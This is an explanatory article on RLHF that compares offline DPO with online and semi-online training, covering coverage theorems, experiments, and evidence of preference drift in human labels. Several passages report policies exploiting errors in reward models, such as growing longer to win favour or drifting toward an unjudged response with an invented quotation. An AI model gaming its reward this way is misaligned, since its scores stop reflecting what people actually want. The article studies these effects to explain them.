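# When offline training falls short of online RLHF as preferences and environments change

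## What do offline and online training mean, and what can go out of date?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to write down as a rule but easy to recognise when comparing responses, such as a helpful tone or a sensible length. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one part of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on web text. The other parts are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

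In RLHF, offline training uses responses and judgements that developers collected beforehand and do not renew. Online training keeps adding new responses from the model, new judgements, or both. If only the responses are new and the judge scoring them is out of date, the scores cannot reflect changes in what people prefer or in how a piece of software works.

### From human choices to a reward

Training starts from a model that already follows instructions. The model is usually called the policy, which is a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over the responses it could give to a prompt. Developers give it a prompt, $x$, and draw two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$. A person then reads both and picks one. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply briskly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop worrying; the other begins with sympathy and suggests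 a single practice run. Both are sound advice, so the choice between them is a matter of preference.

To get from choices to numbers, most RLHF work relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

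The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the two replies have equal rewards, people pick each half of the time. If the sympathetic one scores one point higher, it wins about 73% of comparisons, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in their survey of these methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that the model also implies consistent rankings, whereas real preferences are sometimes circular. More importantly here, the formula leaves out time, so one function $r$ has to account for every comparison in the file, from the first to the last.

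Nobody can observe $r$, so developers train a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, to estimate it. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ until the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

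where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. The finished reward model can score any response to any prompt, including responses that no person has ever read.

The last step trains the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, to earn high scores without moving too far from its starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

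The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy itself produces. The second is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, which compares the policy with the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the starting model, by averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives the main reason for the penalty, which is that the reward model learned from responses like those of the starting model, so its scores are valid only for similar responses. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

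This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. The best policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by its reward. Suppose the reference gives the brisk and the sympathetic reply equally often, the sympathetic one scores a point higher, and $\beta = 0.5$. The best policy then gives the sympathetic reply $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the brisk one.

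### Two ways of training the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that this solution also works backwards. Rearranging it expresses the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward constant $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels as soon as the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy directly, with no separate reward model. Its name is direct preference optimisation (DPO):

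$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta$ is how many times as likely a response is under the policy as under the reference policy, and the average runs over the stored comparisons.

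Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the dispreferred one, relative to the reference policy. The update is strongest for pairs that the policy ranks in the wrong order. At the start, when the policy equals the reference, every pair carries the same weight. Once the policy clearly favours the preferred response in a pair, that pair has almost no further effect. The loss measures only the gap between the two responses, so it does not score a third response that is missing from the file. Standard DPO is offline because the policy generates no responses during training, which also reduces the compute needed.

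Policy-gradient methods go back to the original objective and improve it by trial and error. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The direction of that update, the gradient, is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $J$ is the objective and $R$ is the reward with the KL penalty already subtracted. The subscript $y \sim \pi_\theta$ explains why these methods need new responses. For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability under the current policy. Nobody can list every possible response, so training estimates the sum from a sample, and a sample from the current policy contains each response in the right proportion. A sample from an older policy has the proportions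 of the older policy. Averaging over it gives the wrong direction, unless each response also receives a correcting weight (its probability now, divided by its probability when it was written), and such weights become erratic as the two policies move apart.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, makes a few updates on each batch of responses, uses these correcting weights, and limits how much any update can gain by changing a response's probability. It usually needs another network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces that network's prediction with an average, by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing each response's reward with the group's average. If two out of five attempts at a sum are correct and get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, the average is 0.4, so the correct attempts count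 as $+0.6$ and the others as $-0.4$.

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call responses on-policy if the policy now being updated produced them, and off-policy if an older or different policy did. They add that even if the starting model wrote every response in a DPO dataset, the data is off-policy from the first update onwards, because the model being trained is no longer the one that wrote the responses.

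### What a dataset freezes

A record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a judgement. When the responses are programs or series of clicks, the judgement also depends on the environment in which someone tested them. The prompt, responses, judgement and environment can each go out of date while the others stay current.

Prompts go out of date when people start asking about new things. A dataset collected in the spring contains no questions about a phone released that autumn. Responses go out of date because training changes the model, and this can happen even if nothing outside the model changes. If the dataset compares two clumsy wedding speeches by an early version, it doesn't show which of the polished speeches by the trained version is better.

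Preference judgements go out of date when users' tastes change. Users who once liked emoji and bullet points in advice about sleep may come to find them tiresome, but the dataset still records the answer that uses them as the winner. Test results can also go out of date, because the software environment changes. A script that fetches the weather forecast may work when a tester runs it, then fail after the forecast site moves to a new address.

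In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) distinguish virtual drift, in which new kinds of input appear but the old examples remain correct, from real drift, in which an old input now calls for a different answer. New prompts and responses are virtual drift for a reward model, which has to judge unfamiliar cases but can still rely on what it learned before. A change in people's preferences (preference drift) or in the software behind a task (environment drift) is real drift. Developers can respond to virtual drift by adding examples to the existing dataset. Under real drift, some of the old examples have become wrong, and keeping them pulls the model towards outdated answers. Cossu and colleagues also distinguish changes by their speed. A website can change overnight, whereas tastes tend to shift over months. An old state can also return,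 as when a developer withdraws a faulty release and restores the previous version.

### Old and new responses, old and new feedback

Renewing the responses and renewing the feedback are separate decisions, which gives four combinations.

| | Old feedback | New feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Old responses** | DPO on a stored dataset | Relabelling: people or programs judge the stored responses again |
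| **New responses** | PPO against a fixed reward model | Learning from live users, who react to what the model writes now |

Feedback counts as new in this table if the standard behind it is current. A fixed reward model may score an answer a second after the policy generates it, but the score reflects what people chose when the comparisons were made. Similarly, an automated test that runs a new answer with last year's copy of a library only checks whether the answer works with that version.

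The two mixed cases have opposite weaknesses. PPO against a fixed reward model explores responses that weren't in the dataset, but it keeps rewarding preferences that people may no longer hold. Relabelling the dataset would show how preferences have changed, but only for responses that an earlier model wrote.

Feedback from a language model is harder to classify as old or new. Guo and colleagues propose asking such a model, at every training step, which of two new responses is better. The model learned its general standards of quality during its own training, so its feedback is mostly old. But developers can rewrite its instructions at any time, which can make the feedback partly new if someone has already noticed what changed.

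The literature uses "online" to describe both where responses come from and when feedback is collected. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls an algorithm online if it samples responses from the current policy, even though its reward model is trained on the same stored comparisons that the offline algorithm uses. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) used "online" to mean that people kept labelling new samples during training. Their offline case still used PPO and generated new responses throughout, but people no longer labelled them. PPO against a fixed reward model is therefore online by the 2024 definition and offline by the 2019 one. The terms "online sampling", for drawing new responses from the current policy, and "fresh feedback", for judgements or test results obtained now, avoid this confusion.

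The terms "offline" and "online" don't specify where the prompts come from. In Tang and colleagues' setup, both the online and offline algorithms draw prompts from the same fixed dataset. Of the entries in the table, only live users routinely bring new questions.

### From one batch to continuous updating

Training on a single stored batch is one end of a range. Further along, the most common approach is to train in rounds, which Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe formally in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a stored dataset if they have one. In each round, they update the policy on all the data collected so far, sample pairs of responses to new prompts, collect preferences between the responses, and add those preferences to the dataset. Xiong and colleagues report that Anthropic, for Claude, and Meta, for Llama 2, typically ran such rounds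 weekly, with crowdworkers judging the latest models.

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls this procedure "Iterated-RLHF" or "Online-RLHF". Anthropic's paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), notes that its use of "online" is unconventional, because Anthropic trained a new model in each round instead of continuing to update the same one.

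These rounds were meant mainly to keep up with changes in the model rather than changes in the world. *RLHF Deciphered* explains that a reward model trained on the initial model's mediocre outputs becomes unreliable when scoring much better ones. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) likewise justifies the new data as a way to explore more of the possible prompts and responses. New labels would also reflect a change in users' preferences, but only as a by-product, and only if the paid labellers' preferences had changed in the same way.

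Ziegler and colleagues put the rounds closer together by running labelling and training side by side. They retrained the reward model 19 times during a single PPO run and paused the run whenever the labellers fell behind schedule. The schedule required three quarters of the additional labels by the halfway point. Updates are most frequent in what *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) calls the sequential online setting, where the policy changes after every comparison. That paper uses large batches instead because updating a language model is expensive.

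Moving toward online training adds new data more often, but it does not by itself remove old data. Xiong and colleagues note that Llama 2's developers started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mixture throughout, so even the last round of training relied partly on judgements made before the first round.

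## Why can a fixed dataset fail even when nothing in the world has changed?

A stored dataset can become less useful during training even if every judgement in it is still correct. As the model's responses become less like those in the dataset, the judgements cover less of what the model writes.

### A response that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt asks for a one-line summary of a news story, and the model has three possible responses. A and B are accurate summaries, and C contains an invented quotation. The dataset compares only A with B, and people chose A in 75% of the comparisons. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy has tripled the odds of A against B, relative to the reference policy. Two very different policies do this:

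| | A | B | C | Odds of A against B | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate policy | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Runaway policy | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 3 | 1.23 |

The moderate and runaway policies have the same DPO loss because C does not appear in the calculation. The DPO formula contains $\beta$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which come from the KL penalty, but it compares the policy with the reference only on A and B.

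The difference shows up in new samples. If the runaway policy writes two responses to the prompt, at least one is C more than 99% of the time, and C appears alongside A or B about 15% of the time. A judge who spots the invented quotation in C will prefer the accurate summary, and the update then makes C less likely. This correction depends on the judge, because a reward model trained only on A and B had no examples of invented quotations and may score C highly.

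A KL penalty computed on new samples works without a judge. The samples come from the policy itself, so most of the runaway policy's penalty comes from C, which it writes 4.6 times as often as the reference policy does. The penalty grows as C becomes rarer under the reference. If the reference gave C a probability of 0.001 and split the rest equally between A and B, the runaway policy's divergence would be about 6.1. Averaging $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the stored responses instead would miss the problem, because the runaway policy gives both A and B less probability than the reference does, which makes the logarithms negative.

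### How much the data must cover

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this weakness into a theorem. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the true rewards are bounded, and that the reference policy wrote the responses in the dataset. They measure coverage by how much more often a policy gives a response than the reference policy does. Global coverage puts a limit on this ratio for every possible policy:

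$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\mathrm{glo}} \qquad \text{for all } \pi$$

"Every possible policy" includes, for each possible response, a policy that always gives that response. The reference policy must therefore give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{47}$ different responses of only ten tokens. Their probabilities add up to at most one, so the least likely has a probability of about $10^{-47}$ or less, and $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least about $10^{47}$.

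Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies that stay within some KL divergence $\kappa$ of the reference:

$$\max_{x,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; C_{\kappa} \qquad \text{for all } \pi \text{ with } \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big] \le \kappa$$

The theorem bounds how far a trained policy falls short of the best one on the original objective, the true reward minus the KL penalty. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the learned reward on responses from the reference policy. For DPO, the learned reward is the one the policy implies. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for DPO and $C_{\kappa}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for online RLHF. Without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. Xiong and colleagues had earlier argued that DPO and PPO against a fixed reward model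 both need uniform coverage, and that the number of possible responses makes this extremely hard to achieve. Song and colleagues show that online RLHF can work with less coverage.

A fixed dataset can fail under DPO because DPO does not limit how far the policy can diverge from the reference policy, whereas online RLHF does. An online RLHF policy must do at least as well on its training objective as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. If all the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the policy can gain at most $2R'$ in reward. Its penalty, $\beta$ times its divergence, cannot exceed that gain, so the divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. It is therefore enough for the dataset to cover policies within that divergence. DPO lacks this bound because its implied reward is a logarithm that can take any value on responses outside the dataset, and its training does not measure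 the policy's divergence on the responses it now gives.

Song and colleagues prove DPO's half of the result with an example that has three possible responses, only two of which the reference policy ever gives. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that DPO learns rewards for those two that are each 0.01 points too low. Each then gets about 10% less probability than it should, and the missing probability goes to the third response. Because the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence is infinite and the objective takes its worst possible value, even though the errors on the data were tiny.

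This is a worst case. The proof shows that such a policy can fit the data accurately, but not how often DPO training finds one. A real language model also gives every response a nonzero probability, so its divergence could become very large but not infinite. The guarantee for online RLHF is also limited, because a policy can stay within a KL limit and still give one particular response exponentially more often than the reference does. Song and colleagues therefore have to assume that $C_\kappa$ is reasonably small.

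Some fixes don't require online training. Xiong and colleagues recommend pessimism, which means training the policy against conservative estimates of the reward, and they derive versions of it for PPO and DPO. Song and colleagues note that with pessimism, the dataset in theory only needs to cover the best policy, but that the algorithm behind this result is too demanding to run on large language models.

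"The Importance of Online Data" proposes hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which uses only the least resource-intensive part of online training, generating new responses. Each update computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored comparisons and the KL penalty on a batch of new responses from the current policy. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO doesn't need a reward model.

A 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with HyPO on a standard summarisation dataset won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% with DPO. Its KL divergence from the reference policy was 49, against 69 with DPO. A 1.4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. When Song and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for general chat, DPO lowered its score on the conversation benchmark MT-Bench from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO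 on the summaries. Keeping the policy near the reference prevents some of the damage, but it doesn't show which of the policy's new responses are good.

### Changing only where the responses come from

Tang and colleagues tested how much sampling contributes on its own by using the same loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), online and offline. IPO resembles DPO but trains the difference in log ratios between the preferred and dispreferred responses towards a fixed target.

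The models came from Google's T5 family, and most policies had 770 million parameters. A preference model with 11 billion parameters took the place of human judges and relabelled four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons from the Chatbot Arena website. A smaller "proxy" preference model, trained on the relabelled data, judged the new responses during online training. The large model then compared the finished policies with a fixed baseline.

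A policy can score better simply because it has trained harder, so Tang and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its KL divergence from the starting model. In both online and offline training, win rates rose, then fell as the policies began to exploit errors in what they were learning from. At the same divergence, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summarisation and helpfulness. The offline results include a search over several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths, while the online runs used one configuration, so tuning does not explain the gap.

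To test whether coverage explains the gap, the team saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's judgements, and trained a new policy on the saved data. Training on the data in its original order reproduces the online run apart from numerical noise. When the order was random, the new policy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it saw the same responses and judgements. Performance fell only when the shuffling was substantial.

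Better responses did not solve the problem either. The team used the final online policies, which had very high win rates, to write both responses in every pair, and the large preference model labelled them. A policy trained offline on these pairs barely improved on the starting model, because a comparison between two excellent responses is of little use to a model that would write neither. Datasets worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting model.

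### Why preferred responses can become less likely

Tang and colleagues also tracked the probability of the dataset's preferred responses. It fell during training in all their experiments, and it fell most in the offline ones. The loss decreases when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the dispreferred one. Often this happens because both become less likely but the dispreferred one drops further, which shifts probability to responses outside the dataset.

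This can be desirable. Song and colleagues give an example in which a model represents responses by their features, and one response lies exactly halfway between the other two. Suppose that A is the middle response in the earlier example, and that A, B and C each start with a probability of one third. If people prefer A to B, the model learns to favour the direction from B to A, and C lies further in that direction. When A wins 73% of its comparisons with B, and $\beta = 1$, training ends with probabilities of about 0.24 for A, 0.09 for B and 0.67 for C.

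The preferred response has become less likely even though the data contains no evidence against it. The model has generalised correctly if C is the best summary of all, and wrongly if C contains an invented quotation, but the stored comparisons are the same in both cases.

Sampling from the current policy would get C judged, but the judgment may be inaccurate. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the proxy preference model agreed with the large one less often as online training went on, because the new responses increasingly differed from the proxy's training data. They think this partly explains why the online policies' performance eventually fell.

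### How far the theory and the experiment conflict

Song and colleagues prove that coverage matters, and Tang and colleagues find that coverage alone cannot explain the gap. These findings conflict less than they seem to. The shuffled dataset contained more varied responses than the original one, but a few thousand batches fall far short of global coverage, so the theorem gives no guarantee about a policy trained on them.

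The theorem also assumes that the policy has already learned the rewards accurately on the data, but Tang and colleagues' offline policies ranked only about 60 to 70% of the stored pairs correctly. The theorem doesn't depend on the order of the data, although that order can make a large difference to a network of limited size trained for a limited number of updates.

They disagree about how much of the observed gap coverage explains. Song and colleagues offer coverage as a reason for results like those of Tang and colleagues, but Tang and colleagues' evidence varies with the setting. On the Chatbot Arena data, training on shuffled online pairs came much closer to online performance. Training on shuffled pairs matched online performance when the team replaced IPO with a simpler loss that only makes the winning response in each pair more likely. With that loss, ordinary offline training on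 the Chatbot Arena data also did as well as online training, and slightly better at high KL divergences.

The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data also shrank considerably on two of the three tasks tested as policies grew to 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank much more slowly. This suggests that larger models depend less on the order of the data and that coverage accounts for more of the remaining gap. The shuffled dataset is of limited help to anyone who wants to avoid online training, because an online run has to produce it first.

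### How often the responses need renewing

Slight shuffling did no harm, which suggests that responses need not come from the latest policy. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with a more capable model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated responses with one copy of the model, trained another, and replaced the generating copy with the latest trained version every $s$ updates. Setting $s = 1$ gives fully online training, never replacing the copy gives offline training, and values in between give semi-online training.

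The maths tasks had answers that a program could check, and each DPO pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. The open-ended chat prompts were real requests to ChatGPT. A fixed reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. The team also trained a model with GRPO, always fully online.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two maths tests and the results on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, both judged by GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval results are adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

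| Training | Updates between renewals | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never renewed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
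| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved on the starting model on every benchmark. It achieved more than half of online DPO's gain on Math500 (6.3 points out of 11.3), but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval (7.4 out of 30.8). Semi-online training, which periodically refreshes the copy of the model that generates responses, closed almost the whole gap in maths, even when that copy was up to 100 updates old. In chat, training became unstable with 100 updates between refreshes, and with ten, the Arena-Hard score was 7 points below that of fully online training. Refreshing the copy less often lets many machines generate the responses for a whole interval in parallel.

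Lanchantin and colleagues used the same judge for the offline and online runs, so they come close to isolating the effect of the responses' age. The chat results isolate it better than the maths results because, in maths, the semi-online and online DPO runs also updated the reference policy, while the offline run kept the original one. When the team kept the reference fixed in online maths training, responses could become extremely short and performance could collapse. Some of the maths gap may therefore come from updating the reference. The experiments also cover only one starting model.

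Online sampling improved what the judge measured but could make other abilities worse. Online DPO on chat prompts alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 before training to 35.0. The reward model also gave higher scores to longer answers, and responses grew longer during online and semi-online chat training. The team therefore corrected for length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

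### What a separate reward model adds

A reward model trained on the same dataset as DPO cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the dataset does. But *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that the reward model can extract that information better than DPO can.

One experiment compared offline DPO with three rounds of iterative DPO, training Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters on 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. A larger reward model replaced human judges, both to label the data and to evaluate the results. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy wrote eight responses to each of a third of the prompts. A separate preference model, trained on the original stored data, picked the best and worst responses to each prompt,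 and DPO trained the policy on those pairs.

Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3% against the starting model and the dataset's preferred responses, while iterative DPO had 72.7%. When the team repeated the rounds using the policy's implied reward, instead of the separate preference model, to pick the pairs, the win rate was 66.8%. On these figures, new responses alone added 3.5 points, and the separate preference model added another 5.9.

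Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model scores a response. The separate model ends in a single layer that outputs one number and has about 2,000 parameters in a 1.4-billion-parameter model. DPO instead computes its implied reward by summing log ratios over every token, using an output layer with about 103 million parameters. This flexibility makes it easier for DPO to memorise chance patterns in the data. When the team trained both models on random labels, DPO fitted the labels almost perfectly and became worse at predicting real preferences, while the separate model did not fit them and stayed at chance level.

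The offline method DP3O (distilled preference probability policy optimisation) needs no new responses. It first trains a separate preference model on the stored data, then uses it to estimate the probability that the recorded winner in each stored pair is preferred. DPO treats the recorded winner as certain, whereas DP3O mixes that label with the estimate, so a pair with a nearly even estimate has less influence on the policy.

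DP3O had a 68.0% win rate, closing about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. Training took 1.55 hours, compared with 0.92 for offline DPO and 2.67 for iterative DPO. Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O's performance as comparable to iterative DPO's. That description fits their results with the larger Mistral 7B model better than this experiment, where DP3O remained 4.7 points behind.

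A separate reward model cannot explain the whole gap between offline and online training. In the experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, offline DPO still fell far behind when it trained on pairs picked by the same external judge. A separate preference model also labeled the shuffled dataset that Tang and colleagues used. Both cases suggest that the age and order of the responses contribute to the gap independently.

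Dependence on a separate model also carries a risk, as Zhang and colleagues found when they deliberately flipped some of the stored labels:

| Labels flipped | Offline DPO | DP3O (offline) | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 68.0% | 72.7% |
| 30% | 49.1% | 59.6% | 54.4% |
| 45% | 37.6% | 39.9% | 11.3% |

With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O overtook iterative DPO. With 45% flipped, even plain offline DPO was far ahead of iterative DPO, which got worse every round, falling from 19.3% to 12.8% and then to 11.3%. Each round added new responses from the current policy, but the preference model that chose between them was trained on the faulty labels.

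## How does old preference data mislead training when preferences have changed?

Zhang and colleagues flipped stored labels on purpose, but a correct label can also become wrong when people's preferences change. Adding recent labels does not help much while the old ones outnumber them, because a standard reward model fits the average of all the labels in its training data.

### Why the same comparison can get a different label

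In the earlier example of advice about sleep, answer A uses emoji and bullet points, and answer B is a plain paragraph. Two years ago most judges picked A, and today most pick B. Several quite different events could cause this change.

The same people may have changed their minds. They may have grown tired of emoji, had their tastes changed by the model itself, or found out how the advice worked in practice. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that on-the-spot judgements can mislead when an answer's consequences only appear later.

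Different people may be judging. If a company moves its labelling from one country to another, the majority can switch from preferring A to preferring B even though no individual has changed their mind.

The instructions to annotators may have changed. When a developer tells them to stop rewarding decoration, the labels shift on the day the new guidelines arrive, regardless of the annotators' own preferences.

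Finally, fatigue may affect the judges' choices. Someone at the end of a long shift may pick whichever answer is quicker to skim. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue among the influences on human judgements, along with instructions, culture, expertise and interface design. It recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter "annotator drift".

How a developer should treat old labels depends on why the labels changed. If people have changed their minds, their old labels are poor evidence of what they want now and should count for less. If a new team has replaced the old one, the old labels may still be accurate for the people who gave them, and the developer has to decide whom the model should serve. If the instructions changed, the developer knows when and can drop or relabel everything older. If the judges' condition varies, the newest labels may be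 the worst, and favouring them would make the data worse.

### Dated votes on unchanged models

The best evidence of real drift comes from Chatbot Arena, where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only votes on models with fixed versions, and compared votes on the same pair of models over time.

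The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Fourteen pairs received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Both the individual voters and the mix of voters changed. Among voters active for at least a month, the same voter became harsher by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair of models, the increase was 2.30 points a month. Newcomers were also harsher, by 1.25 points for each month later that they cast their first recorded vote. However, the study identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" can be several people.

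Harder questions could produce the same trend. When Chen and colleagues controlled for the language, content, difficulty and length of the prompts, the rise was still 1.57 points a month. It was 1.30 points for easy, single-exchange questions in English. The public records contain no text, so the team could not check how people judged the same answer on different dates.

The choice of winner was much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner had no trend. Over 7.4 months it moved by no more than 1.9 points in either direction, at 95% confidence, although "both are bad" votes gained about 14 points in the same period. The stronger model's share did fall by up to 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes, covering a small set of early models.

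In RLHF, reward models and DPO learn from which of two answers people prefer. A voter whose standards have risen may now find both answers unacceptable and still think A is better, so the pairwise label stays the same. Rising standards do affect absolute labels, such as a thumbs-up or whether an answer meets the minimum rating for inclusion in the training set. An answer that barely passed in 2023 would more often fail in 2024.

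Chen and colleagues also tested a correction for absolute labels. For each of eighteen models, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers could do something similar by asking judges to re-rate a fixed set of answers in every labelling round. But Chen and colleagues warn against removing all drift, because a measure of current satisfaction should reflect a real rise in what users need.

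Tastes in answers could have changed even though the ranking stayed stable. Voters could come to prefer plain prose to bullet points without changing which model wins overall, and opposite changes in different pairs could cancel out. Still, the kind of drift measured most clearly has little effect on pairwise training.

### Inconsistency that looks like drift

People often contradict themselves without having changed their preferences. In a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer as before in 68% of cases. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

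Three days is a short time for tastes to change, so most of these reversals are probably inconsistency. Random reversals in both directions leave the overall split roughly where it was, or pull a clear majority towards even. In drift, more people move one way than the other, which this test could not detect because it measured only agreement.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses. In 44 cases, a person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. The average difference was 35 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

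The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the person had no real preference but had to enter a number. They attributed 14 to preferences that people form on the spot and four to mistakes in the task. They thought only one reflected a genuine but unsettled view. The researchers chose these cases for their large differences and classified them themselves, so the counts don't give a rate for RLHF data in general. But the cases show why a changed label is weak evidence of a changed preference.

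PluriHarms, a second dataset in the same paper, shows how much the choice of judges can matter. Judges who were consistent across similar prompts gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than inconsistent judges. Removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues compared groups of judges rather than dates, but a company that changes its screening rules between two rounds of labelling could get the same effect.

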